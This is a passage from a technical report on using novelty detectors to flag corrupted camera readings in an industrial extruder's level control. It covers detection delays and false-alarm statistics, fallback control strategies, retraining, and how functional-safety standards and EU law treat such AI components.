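At 20 frames per second, every delay is under a second. But the autoencoder took 65 milliseconds to process each image with 20 reconstructions, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the pixels that most affected the distance estimate. This delayed the autoencoder's alarm by about five frames, which they attribute to slightly heavier rain having little effect on the estimate.

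On recordings from a real car, both detectors usually separated 50 normal episodes from 50 novel ones without error, with delays of about 10 to 14 frames at seven frames per second. The task was fairly easy because the training drive was on cloudy motorways and the novel drive was on sunny residential streets.

The short delays are encouraging for plants, since rain that builds up gradually is much like fog or a film on a lens. A plant can learn very little from the false-alarm figures. One normal braking episode lasted seven seconds, so if the others were similar, the 108 together lasted less than 13 minutes. When no false alarm occurs in a time t, the true rate could still be as high as 3/t at 95% confidence, which here is one every four minutes, or more than 300 a day. The researchers also seem to have tuned the thresholds on the same 200 episodes.

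Plants differ from cars in how fast the view changes. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains that the short window works if the camera samples much faster than the system changes, so that successive frames differ mainly by random noise. A slow process meets this condition easily, but a harmless but unusual view can then fill the whole window with small p-values. The reference images therefore need to include many such views.

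### Slow change

The novelty score can rise slowly for different reasons, which call for different responses. A lens can foul over weeks, and a technician can clean it. Daylight through a window changes with the seasons, and engineers can add images from every season to the training set. A worn screw gradually alters the look of the melt. This is a real change in the process, and the reading may still be correct.

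It is tempting to let the detector keep updating its idea of normal, so that it stops complaining about the seasons. It then learns to accept the dirty lens as well. Suppose the detector compares each day's average score s with a running baseline m:

$$m_t = (1-\lambda)\,m_{t-1} + \lambda\, s_t$$

If the score rises by g per day, the gap between the score and the previous day's baseline settles at g/λ. For example, a film might add 0.1 standard deviations to the score each day. With λ = 1/7, which gives the baseline a memory of about a week, the gap never exceeds 0.7. An alarm set at 3 therefore never sounds, even after two months, when the score is 6 standard deviations above its original level. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would sound after 30 days.

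Vovk and colleagues saw a similar effect, which they call decay, when they trained prediction models on white wines and then switched to red ones. The capital usually grew quickly, but in some runs it stopped growing because the red wines had joined the reference data and no longer looked unusual. In a separate comparison, a score based only on a wine's distance from the training examples raised the alarm after a median of 29 red wines. A score based on a neural network's errors took a median of 55, and it needed the true quality ratings, which a plant wouldn't have in real time.

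A safer approach is to keep the reference images fixed until someone has checked the camera and the reading. Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, built this kind of check into a system that inspects laser welds at the lighting manufacturer Osram. One network classifies each weld as good or defective, and an autoencoder measures how unfamiliar the picture is. The system uses these scores in two ways:

- If a single picture scores above the 97th percentile of the training pictures, the system rejects the classification and an expert labels the picture.
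- If the average score of a batch rises more than three standard deviations above its normal value, the system asks for a repair, such as realigning the camera. If the average is too high again soon after a repair, the product itself has probably changed, so the system asks for retraining with the expert's labels.

Mascha tested the batch check by gradually shifting and rotating the pictures in software, with each repair undoing the distortion. Accuracy, averaged over good and defective welds, was 63.5% without repairs, 84.9% with four repairs at fixed intervals, and 96.2% with the four repairs that the check triggered. A check based on the classifier's own confidence also reached 96.2%, but it triggered 14 repairs. The system had been running in live production for over a year.

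The repair-then-retrain logic would suit a vision sensor well, but the limits would need changing. At one image per second, a limit at the 97th percentile would send the expert about 2,600 normal images a day. The batch limit assumes that images are independent, which is reasonable for separate welds but not for video. If the scores of consecutive frames had a correlation of 0.9, fading steadily for frames further apart, about 22% of normal 50-frame batches would exceed the limit instead of 0.13%.

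### How many images to wait for

The time budget sets the longest possible wait. If T is the time before a trip, T_act is the time needed to switch control and move the valve, and Δt is the time between images, then the number of images n must satisfy

$$\frac{\log(N/F)}{\log(1/p)} \;\le\; n \;\le\; \frac{T - T_{act}}{\Delta t}$$

where F is the acceptable number of false alarms per day. The lower limit comes from Npⁿ ≤ F and assumes independent errors.

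In the extruder's worst case, T is 8 seconds. If switching and valve travel take 5 seconds, 3 seconds are left for detection, so n can be at most 3 at one image per second. With the early detector's p of 0.0143, one false alarm a month requires n = 4, so no value of n meets both limits. At two images per second, n can be as high as 6, and four flags take 2 seconds. The formula overstates this benefit, however, because images half a second apart are even more alike. Engineers should therefore run the detector on several weeks of normal video, count the alarms for each n, and use those counts instead of the formula to choose n.

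According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, by the UK safety regulator HSE, operators need enough time to carry out their response before the situation escalates. Eight seconds is too short, so the first response to a sudden disturbance has to be automatic. A slowly growing film allows more time. If it lowers the reading by 1 point per hour and the process tolerates an error of 5 points, a separate slow test has five hours, or 18,000 images, to detect it.

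### Testing a detector before use

Normal images are plentiful, so engineers can measure the false alarm rate directly by running the detector for a trial period without connecting it to the controller. They need about three months without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a month. The trial should also cover startups, shutdowns, night shifts and every product the plant makes.

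Misses are harder to measure because real disturbances are rare. They should be counted per event rather than per image, because 600 images of one splash show only whether the detector catches that splash. If it catches all of ten separate splashes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes about 60 splashes without a miss.

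Few plants can wait for 60 splashes to happen, but technicians can stage disturbances while operators control the process by hand. The technicians can smear polymer on a removable cover glass, blow steam across the camera's view, dim the lamp or tilt the camera by measured amounts. They should start each disturbance too weak to matter and increase it until the measurement error exceeds the tolerance. A useful detector raises an alarm before the error reaches that limit.

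The test images also have to be separate from the training images. In a second experiment by Pulsipher and colleagues, a network estimated the angle of a pole balanced on a moving cart. They took 22,770 images from simulated runs, added a foggy copy of each, and divided the collection at random into training and test sets. Many test images therefore had a near-identical neighbouring image, or their own foggy or clear version, in the training set. Holding out entire days of video for testing avoids this overlap.

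Simulated disturbances are useful for finding weaknesses early, but they probably make a detector look better than it is. Software often applies them to unusually uniform pictures, where almost any change stands out, whereas a real camera's normal images already include dust, reflections and changing light. Real films and fog also build up gradually, and the early stages are the hardest to detect. Tuning the detector on the same simulated effects used to test it inflates the results further, so engineers should reserve at least one disturbance, such as fog, for the final test.

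## What the control system does after an image is flagged

An alarm from the novelty detector protects the process only if the control system has a *fallback*, which is what the system does when it stops using the vision sensor, and a safe way to start using the sensor again.

### The cart-pole simulation

Pulsipher and colleagues tested SAFE-OCC inside a control loop, using the simulated pole on a moving cart. A PID controller pushed the cart left or right to keep the pole upright, based on the network's estimate of the pole's angle. The network's 45,540 clear and foggy images came from 1,000 runs with random pushes. The detector used only features from the last block.

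They then ran the loop four times, for up to 400 time steps each. One run had clear images throughout. In the others, fog, splatter or square blockages appeared at step 150.

In fog, which the network had been trained on, the controller kept the pole up and the novelty score stayed below the threshold. With splatter or blockages, the score crossed the threshold as soon as the disturbance began. The readings became very inaccurate at the same moment, and the pole soon fell.

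The detector was right in all four runs, but each condition was run only once, with simulated images. Nothing acted on the alarm, so the experiment does not show whether detection would help the process recover. Pulsipher and colleagues propose a safety system that follows fixed rules, such as raising an alarm and prompting the operator to take over, and leave its design to later research.

The design takes some thought even for the pole. The cart accepts only two commands, left and right, so repeating the last command would have toppled the pole too.

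### The possible fallbacks

The ExxonMobil patent allows the control system to disregard low-confidence readings, which prevents drastic moves based on bad data. The valve still needs a position, so the rule must also specify how to set it when a reading is disregarded.

The controller could keep using **the last good reading**. In the extruder model, the level setpoint is 60%, the equipment trips at 80%, and a valve opening of 50% balances the outflow. If the last good reading was 58%, the controller calculates a constant error of 2 points, opens the valve to 54% and keeps opening it by 0.04 points per second. The actual level reaches 80% in about 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

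**Holding the valve** avoids that steady opening, but the position at which it is held matters. Suppose splatter lowers the reading by 10 points and the detector needs three seconds to raise the alarm. By then the controller has opened the valve to about 68%. If the system freezes it there, the vessel trips 42 seconds later. The system should return the valve to its position before the first flagged image, or to its average position over the preceding minute.

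**A process model**, such as the material balance described earlier, can replace the reading for a while. Unlike a held valve, it responds when the feed pressure changes. But flow-meter errors accumulate, and a meter that reads 1% high is as bad as holding the valve half a point away from balance.

**Another instrument** is better if it works at that moment, but the extruder's ordinary level instruments may not work during startup and shutdown. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this fallback on their simulated taxiing aircraft. When the failure detector flagged an image, the controller steered by a simulated satellite position instead, and the aircraft left the runway from far fewer starting points. The test was easier than real use because the backup gave the true position and heading with only some random noise added, while a real backup can be wrong in other ways.

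The other fallback used no extra sensor. It cut the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image until a safe image arrived or the aircraft stopped. The share of starting states that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, so more than half of the failures remained. The gentle braking may be part of the reason, since a full stop from 5 metres per second takes 500 flagged images, or 20 seconds and 50 metres at the system's 25 images per second. An extruder could slow down too, and halving its feed and screw speed together also halves any mismatch between inflow and outflow.

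**Handing over to the operator** carries a risk specific to vision sensors because the operator watches the same camera. A person can often judge the level through light fog or around a smear, but if splatter hides the surface, the operator and the controller must both rely on other instruments.

**Shutting down** ends the danger from a rising level but stops production. The extruder's ordinary level instruments are least reliable during shutdown, so the shutdown should follow a fixed sequence that doesn't depend on knowing the level.

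### How long the valve can stay still

Suppose the valve is held while inflow and outflow differ slightly. If M is the distance to the trip point, Δq the mismatch in points of valve opening, and a the rise in level per second for each point (0.025 in the model), the time to a trip is

$$t = \frac{M}{a\,|\Delta q|}$$

| Excess inflow | Rise in level per minute | Time to trip from 60% | Time to trip from 75% |
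|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.75 points | 27 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 1 point | 1.5 points | 13 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 points | 3 points | 6.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 5 points | 7.5 points | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |

The mismatch may also grow. If it starts at zero and increases by d points per second, the time is √(2M/(ad)). For an increase of half a point per minute and a start at 60%, the time is a little over seven minutes.

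Engineers can estimate the likely mismatch from old records. While automatic control works, the valve moves to match the outflow, so its movements show how far the balance drifts. If the valve has never moved more than 2 points in any five minutes, holding it for five minutes should raise the level by at most 15 points. If the level starts at 60%, that leaves a margin of 5 points. After five minutes, a timer should start the next fallback, whether or not anyone has answered the alarm.

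A tank that drains by gravity tolerates a fixed valve position better, because its outflow rises with the level. If the feed is 2% too high, a level of 60% settles at 60 × 1.02² = 62.4%, and the valve can stay where it is as long as nothing else changes.

### Keeping the fallback within reach

A fallback that is safe from one state can be dangerous from another. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give the example of a drone that lands when its vision fails, which is a bad idea above a busy road. They define a *recovery set*, a set of safe states that the system can stay in without the camera. If x is the state, g(x) the measurements that still work, π the fallback rule and w any disturbance within known limits, then R is a recovery set if

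$$x \in R \;\Longrightarrow\; f\big(x,\, \pi(g(x)),\, w\big) \in R$$

where f gives the next state. During normal operation, their controller plans two paths at every step, one towards the goal and one into a recovery set, and it makes only moves that keep the second path open. In simulation, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had found a path to a safe landing on the far side. A drone that worked out its fallback after losing its vision came down on the road.

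For the extruder, stopping the feed and the screw together creates a recovery set, because nothing then flows in or out. Holding the valve does not, because even a tiny mismatch between inflow and outflow eventually trips or empties the vessel. The operating level must also leave enough time to reach the recovery set. A setpoint of 75% leaves a quarter as much time as one of 60%, so a plant that relies on holding the valve may have to run at a lower level.

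Sinha and colleagues also connected a detector to a fallback and measured the result, which the cart-pole study did not do. A simulated aircraft taxied by camera and braked to a stop when an autoencoder's reconstruction error was too high. They set the threshold using 100 runs in changing weather and tested it on 900 more. With the allowed risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that braked would otherwise have failed. The test weather came from the same range as the 100 runs, and the risk guarantee weakens outside that range.

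The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes robotic systems in which a large language model selects or devises a fallback during operation. Fixed rules are probably better for a plant with a handful of known options, because engineers can test every branch in advance.

### Stopping the integral term

When the detector raises an alarm, the control system has to mark the reading as bad in a way that the controller recognises. The vision sensor could send the fault current that ordinary transmitters use, such as 3.2 mA. Someone must check that the controller treats this current as a fault, because if it converts the current to a level instead, it gets −5% and opens the valve fully.

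The controller must also stop adding up the error. If I is the integral term's contribution to the valve position, the rule is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \begin{cases} K_i\, e & \text{if the reading is good} \\ 0 & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

Without this rule, a reading stuck 10 points low would wind up the integral term by 120 points during a ten-minute lens cleaning, more than the valve's whole range. If an operator is controlling the valve by hand, it may not move during the cleaning, but the stored sum takes effect when automatic control resumes. The integral term also accumulates error in the few seconds before the alarm, so the system should reset it to its value before the first flagged image.

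Disconnecting a bad reading completely is also safer than giving it less weight. *PROOF* (2026) trained a legged robot to walk without vision when its depth camera is unreliable. The robot's network learned to set its visual features to zero in that case, but small leftover values could still affect its movements, so the researchers added a separate gate controlled by the network's uncertainty.

### Switching without a jump

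Suppose an operator has held the valve at 46% by hand and the level is now 57%. If automatic control resumes with I at zero, the controller sees an error of 3 points and moves the valve to 56% at once, a jump of 10 points. To prevent this, the system chooses I so that the controller's first output equals the valve's present position:

$$I(t_0) = z(t_0) - K_p\, e(t_0)$$

Here z is measured from the resting position of 50%, so I = −4 − 2 × 3 = −10. The valve starts at 46% and opens gradually. Control engineers call this *bumpless transfer*. A small drawback is that the level dips to about 56% before it recovers.

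Switching instruments needs the same treatment. Without it, if the camera's last good reading was 60% and the pressure instrument reads 64%, the controller closes the valve by 8 points even though the melt has not moved.

### Switching back and forth

A disturbance near the detector's threshold can make the system repeatedly switch the sensor in and out of control. Suppose a film on the lens causes the detector to flag half of the images at random, at one image per second. If the sensor regains control after three unflagged images in a row, it does so after 14 seconds on average, with the film still on the lens. If the rule requires 60 in a row, the sensor practically never regains control. On a clean lens with a false-flag rate of 1.43%, the 60-image rule returns control after about 96 seconds on average, which most plants could accept. These averages assume independent flags, but real flags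 come in bursts. A deadband on the novelty score also reduces repeated switching.

In *Hybrid Visual Servoing of Tendon-driven Continuum Robots*, Danesh, Janabi-Sharifi and Aghili (2025) tested switching between two controllers on a real, flexible half-metre arm with a camera at its tip. The more precise controller tracks four points in the picture. The fallback is a learned network that converts the whole picture into tendon movements. The system uses the precise controller when the picture is close enough to the target picture and the four points are visible.

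The researchers blocked the camera's view and turned the lights on and off at random. Each time the points disappeared, the network took over from the precise controller until they came back. The arm kept working throughout. Training on images with shadows and black rectangles had prepared the network well for these disturbances.

The combined system came close to the target in 115 steps, compared with 175 for the network alone, and its tendon commands covered less than half the total distance. This is good evidence that frequent switching can work on a slow machine that tolerates errors. However, the published algorithm has a single threshold and no minimum time in either mode, so it does not prevent rapid switching when an image stays near the threshold, which makes that part of the design unsuitable for a plant.

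### What the operator needs

McConnell, Georgis and colleagues describe ExxonMobil's plans for more autonomous plants in *Digital Transformation and Expanding Capabilities of Industrial Process Control and Optimization*. They name computer vision for monitoring and control as an early success, but say that plants still need operators during transient operation and abnormal events, when operators may have to adjust hundreds of variables. The company is describing its own work, but it has little reason to exaggerate the need for operators.

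An alarm that reads "novelty score high" is of little use to an operator. A better one would read "Level camera unreliable since 14:02. Feed valve held at 50%. Last trusted level 60%. Trip possible from 14:08. Compare pressure instrument, then check lens." The operator learns what the control system has already done and how much time is left before a possible trip. The screen should also stop displaying the bad reading as if it were normal.

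The camera alarm has to compete for operators' attention with the alarms they already get, about one a minute in petrochemical plants. One splash can also trigger low-level and rate-of-change alarms by causing a false reading. The system should group these under the camera alarm but keep any alarm from an independent level instrument separate, since that may be the only true one.

Automation also gives operators less practice at manual control. Before the vision sensor was installed, they judged the melt by eye on every shift. If the sensor now fails for ten minutes once a month and five crews share the work, each crew controls the level by hand for about 24 minutes a year, always when the picture is bad. Regular manual sessions would maintain the skill, and technicians could stage disturbances during them to test the detector. McConnell and colleagues list training simulators among the standard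 applications in their plants, and these could include splattered and foggy video.

### Returning the sensor to service

Published systems differ in when they start relying on the camera again. The flexible arm returns to its precise controller as soon as the points reappear, and Chakraborty's aircraft resumes normal control at the first safe image. Sinha and colleagues' system never switches back during a run.

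A plant could combine these policies. After a puff of steam that clears within a minute or so, the sensor can resume automatically. After a longer interruption, someone should confirm that the reading is right, because the novelty score also falls if the video freezes on a good picture.

The control system can try to fix some faults automatically. *InFeR* (2025) describes a navigation robot that backs up or turns when its view becomes unfamiliar, and stops to ask a person for help after a set number of failed attempts. Similarly, a system whose camera has an air jet or a wiper could try to clean the camera, perhaps twice, before calling a technician.

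Cleaning by hand can move the camera, so the technician should check the reference marks afterwards. The sensor can then run for several minutes without controlling anything while the operator compares its readings with another instrument or with the picture from the cleaned camera. If the readings agree, the operator restores automatic control with a bumpless transfer. If the cause was a new material or a permanent change in the view, an engineer should decide whether to restore automatic control.

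### Retraining on the flagged images

The ExxonMobil patent's remedy for transparent polymer is to retrain on the flagged images, and this suits any lasting change. A person or another instrument has to supply the labels, because training the sensor on its own readings would teach it to repeat its errors. Completely obscured images should still stay out of the training set.

Retraining a vision-based sensor can cause new failures in other conditions. Chakraborty and colleagues retrained their taxiing network on images that had led to failures at one airport. The set of starting states that led to failure shrank by 20%, and the network's average error at a second airport fell by 10%. But from some starting points at the second airport, the retrained controller left the runway when the old one had not. The researchers attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier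 abilities as it learns new ones. They had tried to prevent it by keeping the original images in the training set and balancing them with the new ones.

Retraining is also slow. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) say that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days, and that changing a validated model can invalidate its certification. They instead leave the model unchanged and add a limited correction to its output. A language model infers from maintenance logs what has probably changed, such as a sensor's zero point or the feed. The system combines this inference with process signals and delayed laboratory values, and shrinks the correction towards zero when the evidence is weak.

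They tested the correction on models that estimate the concentration of slurry leaving a mine-waste thickener from ordinary process signals instead of images. For changes barely visible in those signals, the correction cut the average error by about 20%. The language model contributed little to this reduction, since replacing its judgments with a neutral starting assumption raised the error by less than 1%. Removing the limit on risky corrections lowered the error on these hidden changes from 18.3 to 5.3 in the study's units, but raised the error on visible changes by about a third.

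This kind of correction could work for a camera that has slipped and now reads 10 points high at every level. It can't help with splatter, because the error changes with the level and the shape of the smear.

After any retraining, engineers also have to refit the detector and repeat its tests. They can run the retrained model alongside the old one for a few weeks before using it for control, and keep the old one ready in case the new one does worse on images the old one handled correctly.

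## How far a novelty detector can count as a safety measure

Engineers can count a safeguard towards a plant's safety only if it is likely to work when other safeguards have failed, and if they can estimate how often it will fail. Both conditions are hard for a novelty detector to meet, because it shares parts with the sensor it checks and its miss rate depends on which disturbances occur.

### Layers of protection

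Process plants put several safeguards, called *layers of protection*, between a fault and an accident. In the extruder, the ordinary control system keeps the level near its setpoint. If the level strays, an alarm prompts an operator to step in. If the level still reaches 80%, a *safety instrumented system*, which is separate from the ordinary controls, stops the feed to bring the process to a safe state. Physical devices, such as a relief valve or an overflow line, limit the damage without electronics.

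To estimate how often an accident will happen, engineers multiply the frequency f of the initial fault by the probability p that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

$$F = f \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots$$

Suppose a corrupted reading occurs once a year, the operator fails to respond in time in one case in 10, and the safety instrumented system fails in one case in 100. The vessel then overfills about once in 1,000 years. This estimate holds only if the layers fail independently. If the operator judges the level from the same splattered camera, the operator's response may add almost no protection, and the vessel could overfill about once in 100 years.

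The vision sensor is part of the ordinary control system, and its corrupted reading is the initial fault in this calculation. The safety instrumented system therefore needs its own level measurement. If it used the camera, a corrupted reading could delay or prevent the trip, as it can with an alarm.

The detector is also part of the ordinary control system. When it works, that system recovers from one of its own faults before any other protection layer has to act.

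### What the detector shares with the sensor

A SAFE-OCC detector uses images from the sensor's camera and features from the sensor's network, and would normally run on the same computer. Frozen video, or a smear that is misclassified as the melt's surface, can therefore make both the sensor and the detector fail. If the computer hangs, it produces no new readings or alarms, although a simple watchdog timer can detect that. The fallback also acts through the same feed valve, so even a correct alarm is useless if the valve is stuck.

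The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* separates "filters", which use the model's own features, from "wrappers", which are additional programs around the model. A filter needs only one network, but its performance is tightly coupled to the model's. An autoencoder that works on the raw image does not share the model's features, but it still depends on the camera.

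A second check can add much less protection if it fails for some of the same reasons as the novelty detector. Suppose each misses 10% of corrupting events. If they fail independently, 1% of these events get past both, but that rises to at least 5% if half of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the second check.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists ways to make redundant AI components less likely to fail together. Different teams can build them, using different training data, labelling rules, computers and kinds of sensor. For the extruder, a different kind of sensor probably matters most, because a dirty lens can make two programs fail together even if different teams built them, but it wouldn't affect a scale under the vessel.

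### Diagnostic coverage

Safety engineers rate a self-check by its *diagnostic coverage* (DC), the share of dangerous faults that it finds:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_D}$$

Here λ_D is the rate of dangerous faults and λ_DD is the rate of those that the check detects. The others last until the next inspection. If inspections are T years apart, a missed fault starts, on average, halfway between two of them and lasts for T/2. The device therefore spends about this share of its time in a failed state that nobody knows about:

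$$PFD_{avg} \approx (1-DC)\,\lambda_D\,\frac{T}{2}$$

This is the average *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a protective device is out of action at the moment the plant needs it. The formula assumes that the plant deals with every detected fault at once. With one corrupting event a year, 90% detection and monthly inspection, it gives

$$(1-0.9)\times 1\times\frac{1/12}{2}\approx 0.004$$

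IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The range for SIL 2 is 0.001 to 0.01, so 0.004 looks good.

But the formula is for a device that is needed only in an emergency. If a high-level switch fails in March and the level doesn't rise dangerously until October, the monthly inspection will probably find the fault in time. The vision sensor controls the valve continuously, so a fault in the sensor itself causes the emergency. In the extruder model, a reading stuck 10 points low takes the level to the trip point in about half a minute. Even a film that lowers the reading by only 1 point per hour uses up the 20-point margin in less than a day.

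For functions in continuous use, IEC 61508 sets limits on the frequency of dangerous failures instead. The same assumptions give

$$(1-DC)\,\lambda_D = 0.1 \text{ per year} \approx 1.1\times 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

The sensor and detector together fall just short of SIL 1, the lowest level, which requires a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Monthly inspections do not change their combined rate, because it does not depend on the inspection interval T.

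### Why the coverage has no fixed value

The coverage figure of 90% is also doubtful. Engineers developed these calculations for random hardware faults, such as a worn component in a transmitter, but a detector's misses are mostly *systematic failures*. IEC 61508, as quoted in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems, defines these as failures that follow deterministically from a cause and stop only when someone changes the design, the procedures or another relevant factor (full text in Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). A detector that accepts the view from a slipped camera will therefore accept the same view every time, unless someone changes the detector.

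The coverage is therefore an average over the kinds of disturbance that a plant experiences:

$$DC = \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

where w_i is the share of corrupting events that are of kind i, and d_i is the share of those that the detector catches. Suppose a detector catches every splash but no camera slips. If nine in ten corrupting events are splashes, its coverage is 90%. In a plant with a loose bracket, where half the events are slips, the same detector has a coverage of 50%. Nobody can assign a weight to a disturbance that nobody has thought of.

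Measuring the coverage in service would take too long. At one event a year, engineers would need 29 years without a miss to show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. Staging disturbances is much faster, but it measures d_i only for the kinds staged and does not measure the weights. Car makers have a similar problem. *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026) reports that fault injection and coverage calculations do not transfer cleanly to neural networks.

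### What the process-safety standards require

IEC 61508 applies to safety equipment in every industry. It requires the maker of a sensor used in a safety function to show that random hardware failures are rare enough, that the design has enough redundancy for the safety integrity level (SIL), and that careful development has kept systematic faults out of the hardware and software.

The software requirements are the hardest for a trained network to meet. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, but Ladkin notes that its use for safety software is controversial.

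IEC 61511 adapts this approach to process plants. A plant may use a sensor in a safety instrumented system if the maker developed it to IEC 61508, or if records of earlier use show that it is dependable in similar conditions. Few vision sensors are likely to have such records. Some devices, such as the extruder's camera, would upset ordinary control if they failed and so create the need for a safety function. The standard does not allow that function to use the same device unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

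Under IEC 61511, a protection layer within the control system can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk unless engineers design that system to the standard. They also may not assume that the control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. When a fault in the control system starts the sequence of events, at most one protection layer in that system can count, and it must be independent of the fault.

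An assessor can therefore credit a detector in the control system with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, however well it does in tests. The detector shares a camera with the faulty sensor, so an assessor could reasonably give it no credit.

### AI in safety functions

When TR 5469 came out in January 2024, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The report gives information, not requirements. It includes an example of a scheme that sorts uses of AI by their role, from level A (inside a safety system) to level D (no effect on safety). Different arrangements of the extruder would probably fall into these levels:

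| Arrangement | Usage level |
|---|---|
| The vision sensor's reading triggers the safety trip | A1: AI can make automated decisions in a safety system |
| A novelty detector checks a camera in the safety system but only reports to staff | A2: AI works in a safety system without making automated decisions |
| The vision sensor controls the feed, and separate equipment trips it | C: AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
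| The vision sensor only records levels on an isolated computer | D: AI has no effect on the safety function |

Ordinary control falls under level C because a bad reading makes the safety system act more often. (Level B is for AI that engineers use only while developing a safety system.)

The scheme also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional design and testing methods. For Class III, no adequate methods were known in 2024, even at level C. The Bureau of Indian Standards text puts deep-learning models in Class II or III. Moving the trip to separate equipment therefore makes the safety argument easier, but engineers still need good evidence that the vision sensor works. At levels A to C, the scheme allows training only before use, which rules out a detector that keeps updating its model of normal images.

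One design in TR 5469 uses a monitor to switch from the AI component to a conventional backup. SAFE-OCC would work in much the same way if it had a fallback. If a monitor also uses AI, engineers have to consider how independent it is of the component it monitors.

Another design uses conventional software to keep the AI component's output within safe limits, for example by restricting the range of the extruder's valve. This restriction requires no judgement about the image, but it only slows the rise in level. According to the technical report, simple limits are usually not enough for processes that respond gradually, because what is safe depends on the state of the process. In the extruder, that state is the level, which the camera is used to measure.

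Ladkin mainly objects that TR 5469 describes AI as a learned model that an algorithm consults, which does not fit aircraft in which a network's output directly modifies the commands to the control surfaces. The extruder fits the description better, since its network supplies a reading and a conventional PID controller calculates the valve position. Ladkin would still want an argument that the extruder's model is accurate on every query that could contribute to a hazard, including images taken through a dirty lens.

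A follow-up document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain actual requirements. According to its project record, ISO/IEC registered Part 1 in May 2024, and the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from June, still listed the document as a draft, so engineers should treat it as a draft until they confirm that a final version exists.

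The planned requirements cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system. The German standards body DIN describes them on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, as meant for use with existing safety standards, so IEC 61511's limits on credit would presumably still apply. The functional safety company exida (2025) expects the next version of IEC 61508 to turn the content of TR 5469 into requirements.

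### European law

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies to new machines, including extruders, and to existing ones after a substantial modification. An outside body will have to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This might include a vision sensor that triggers the safety trip, although lawyers could argue about whether a network with fixed weights is self-evolving. It would not include a sensor used only for ordinary control, but the regulation still requires makers to design control systems so that faults do not lead to hazardous situations.

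The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI safety components. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as safety components in the supply of heating or electricity, which could include those in a waste incinerator that feeds a heating network. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Makers should check how the amended Act divides responsibility with the Machinery Regulation.

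The AI Act may still apply to a camera kept out of the safety system, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, even if they perform no safety function. A separate trip that works without the camera would help a plant argue that a failure of the vision sensor does not create such a danger.

### A safety argument for the extruder

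A *safety case* is a set of claims and evidence that justifies operating a system. For the detector, the 2025 review recommends measurable requirements, such as a detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, instead of a general demand for robustness. It also warns against using accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious harm the other 1% of the time.

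For the extruder, the main claim would be that a corrupted camera reading will not overfill the vessel. It depends on several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Can present evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The safety trip works without the camera | A separate level instrument and regular trip tests | Yes in normal running, but **not during startup and shutdown** if the instrument is unreliable then |
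| The sensor is accurate on familiar images | Errors on whole days of video kept out of training | Yes |
| Engineers know which disturbances corrupt the reading, and how often they occur | Maintenance records and a hazard study | **No** |
| The detector catches at least 90% of corrupting events in time | Staged splatter, steam, dimming and camera movement | **Only for the kinds staged** |
| Detection, switching and valve movement take less than 8 seconds | The slowest response measured on the plant's own equipment | Yes |
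| The fallback keeps the level safe until someone takes over | Valve records and timed trials | Yes, for a limited time |
| A fault that defeats the detector leaves another check working | A list of shared parts and a test that disables each one | **Only for known faults** |
| The other claims stay true after retraining or a change of polymer | Version records and repeated tests | Yes, if the plant repeats the tests each time |

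More testing cannot fully support the claim about which disturbances occur, because no list of disturbances is complete. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review, describes it as challenging to estimate how often a system will leave the conditions it was designed for and how well it will perform outside them. Response times are easier to establish, but engineers have to measure them on site because very few published studies report running times, and even fewer report the slowest case.

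In normal operation, the main claim does not depend on the detector, because the separate trip alone limits overfilling to about once in 100 years at the failure rates assumed earlier. During startup, the trip may have no reliable level measurement, and the evidence for the detector is too weak for it to replace the trip.

### Availability or safety credit

A plant with a working trip can use the detector only to improve availability, the share of time the plant can run. If corrupting events would otherwise trip the extruder once a year, a detector that catches 90% of them, with a good fallback, prevents about nine shutdowns in ten years. Engineers still design the safety system for one event a year, so if the detector turns out to be useless, the plant loses production but the calculated accident rate stays the same.

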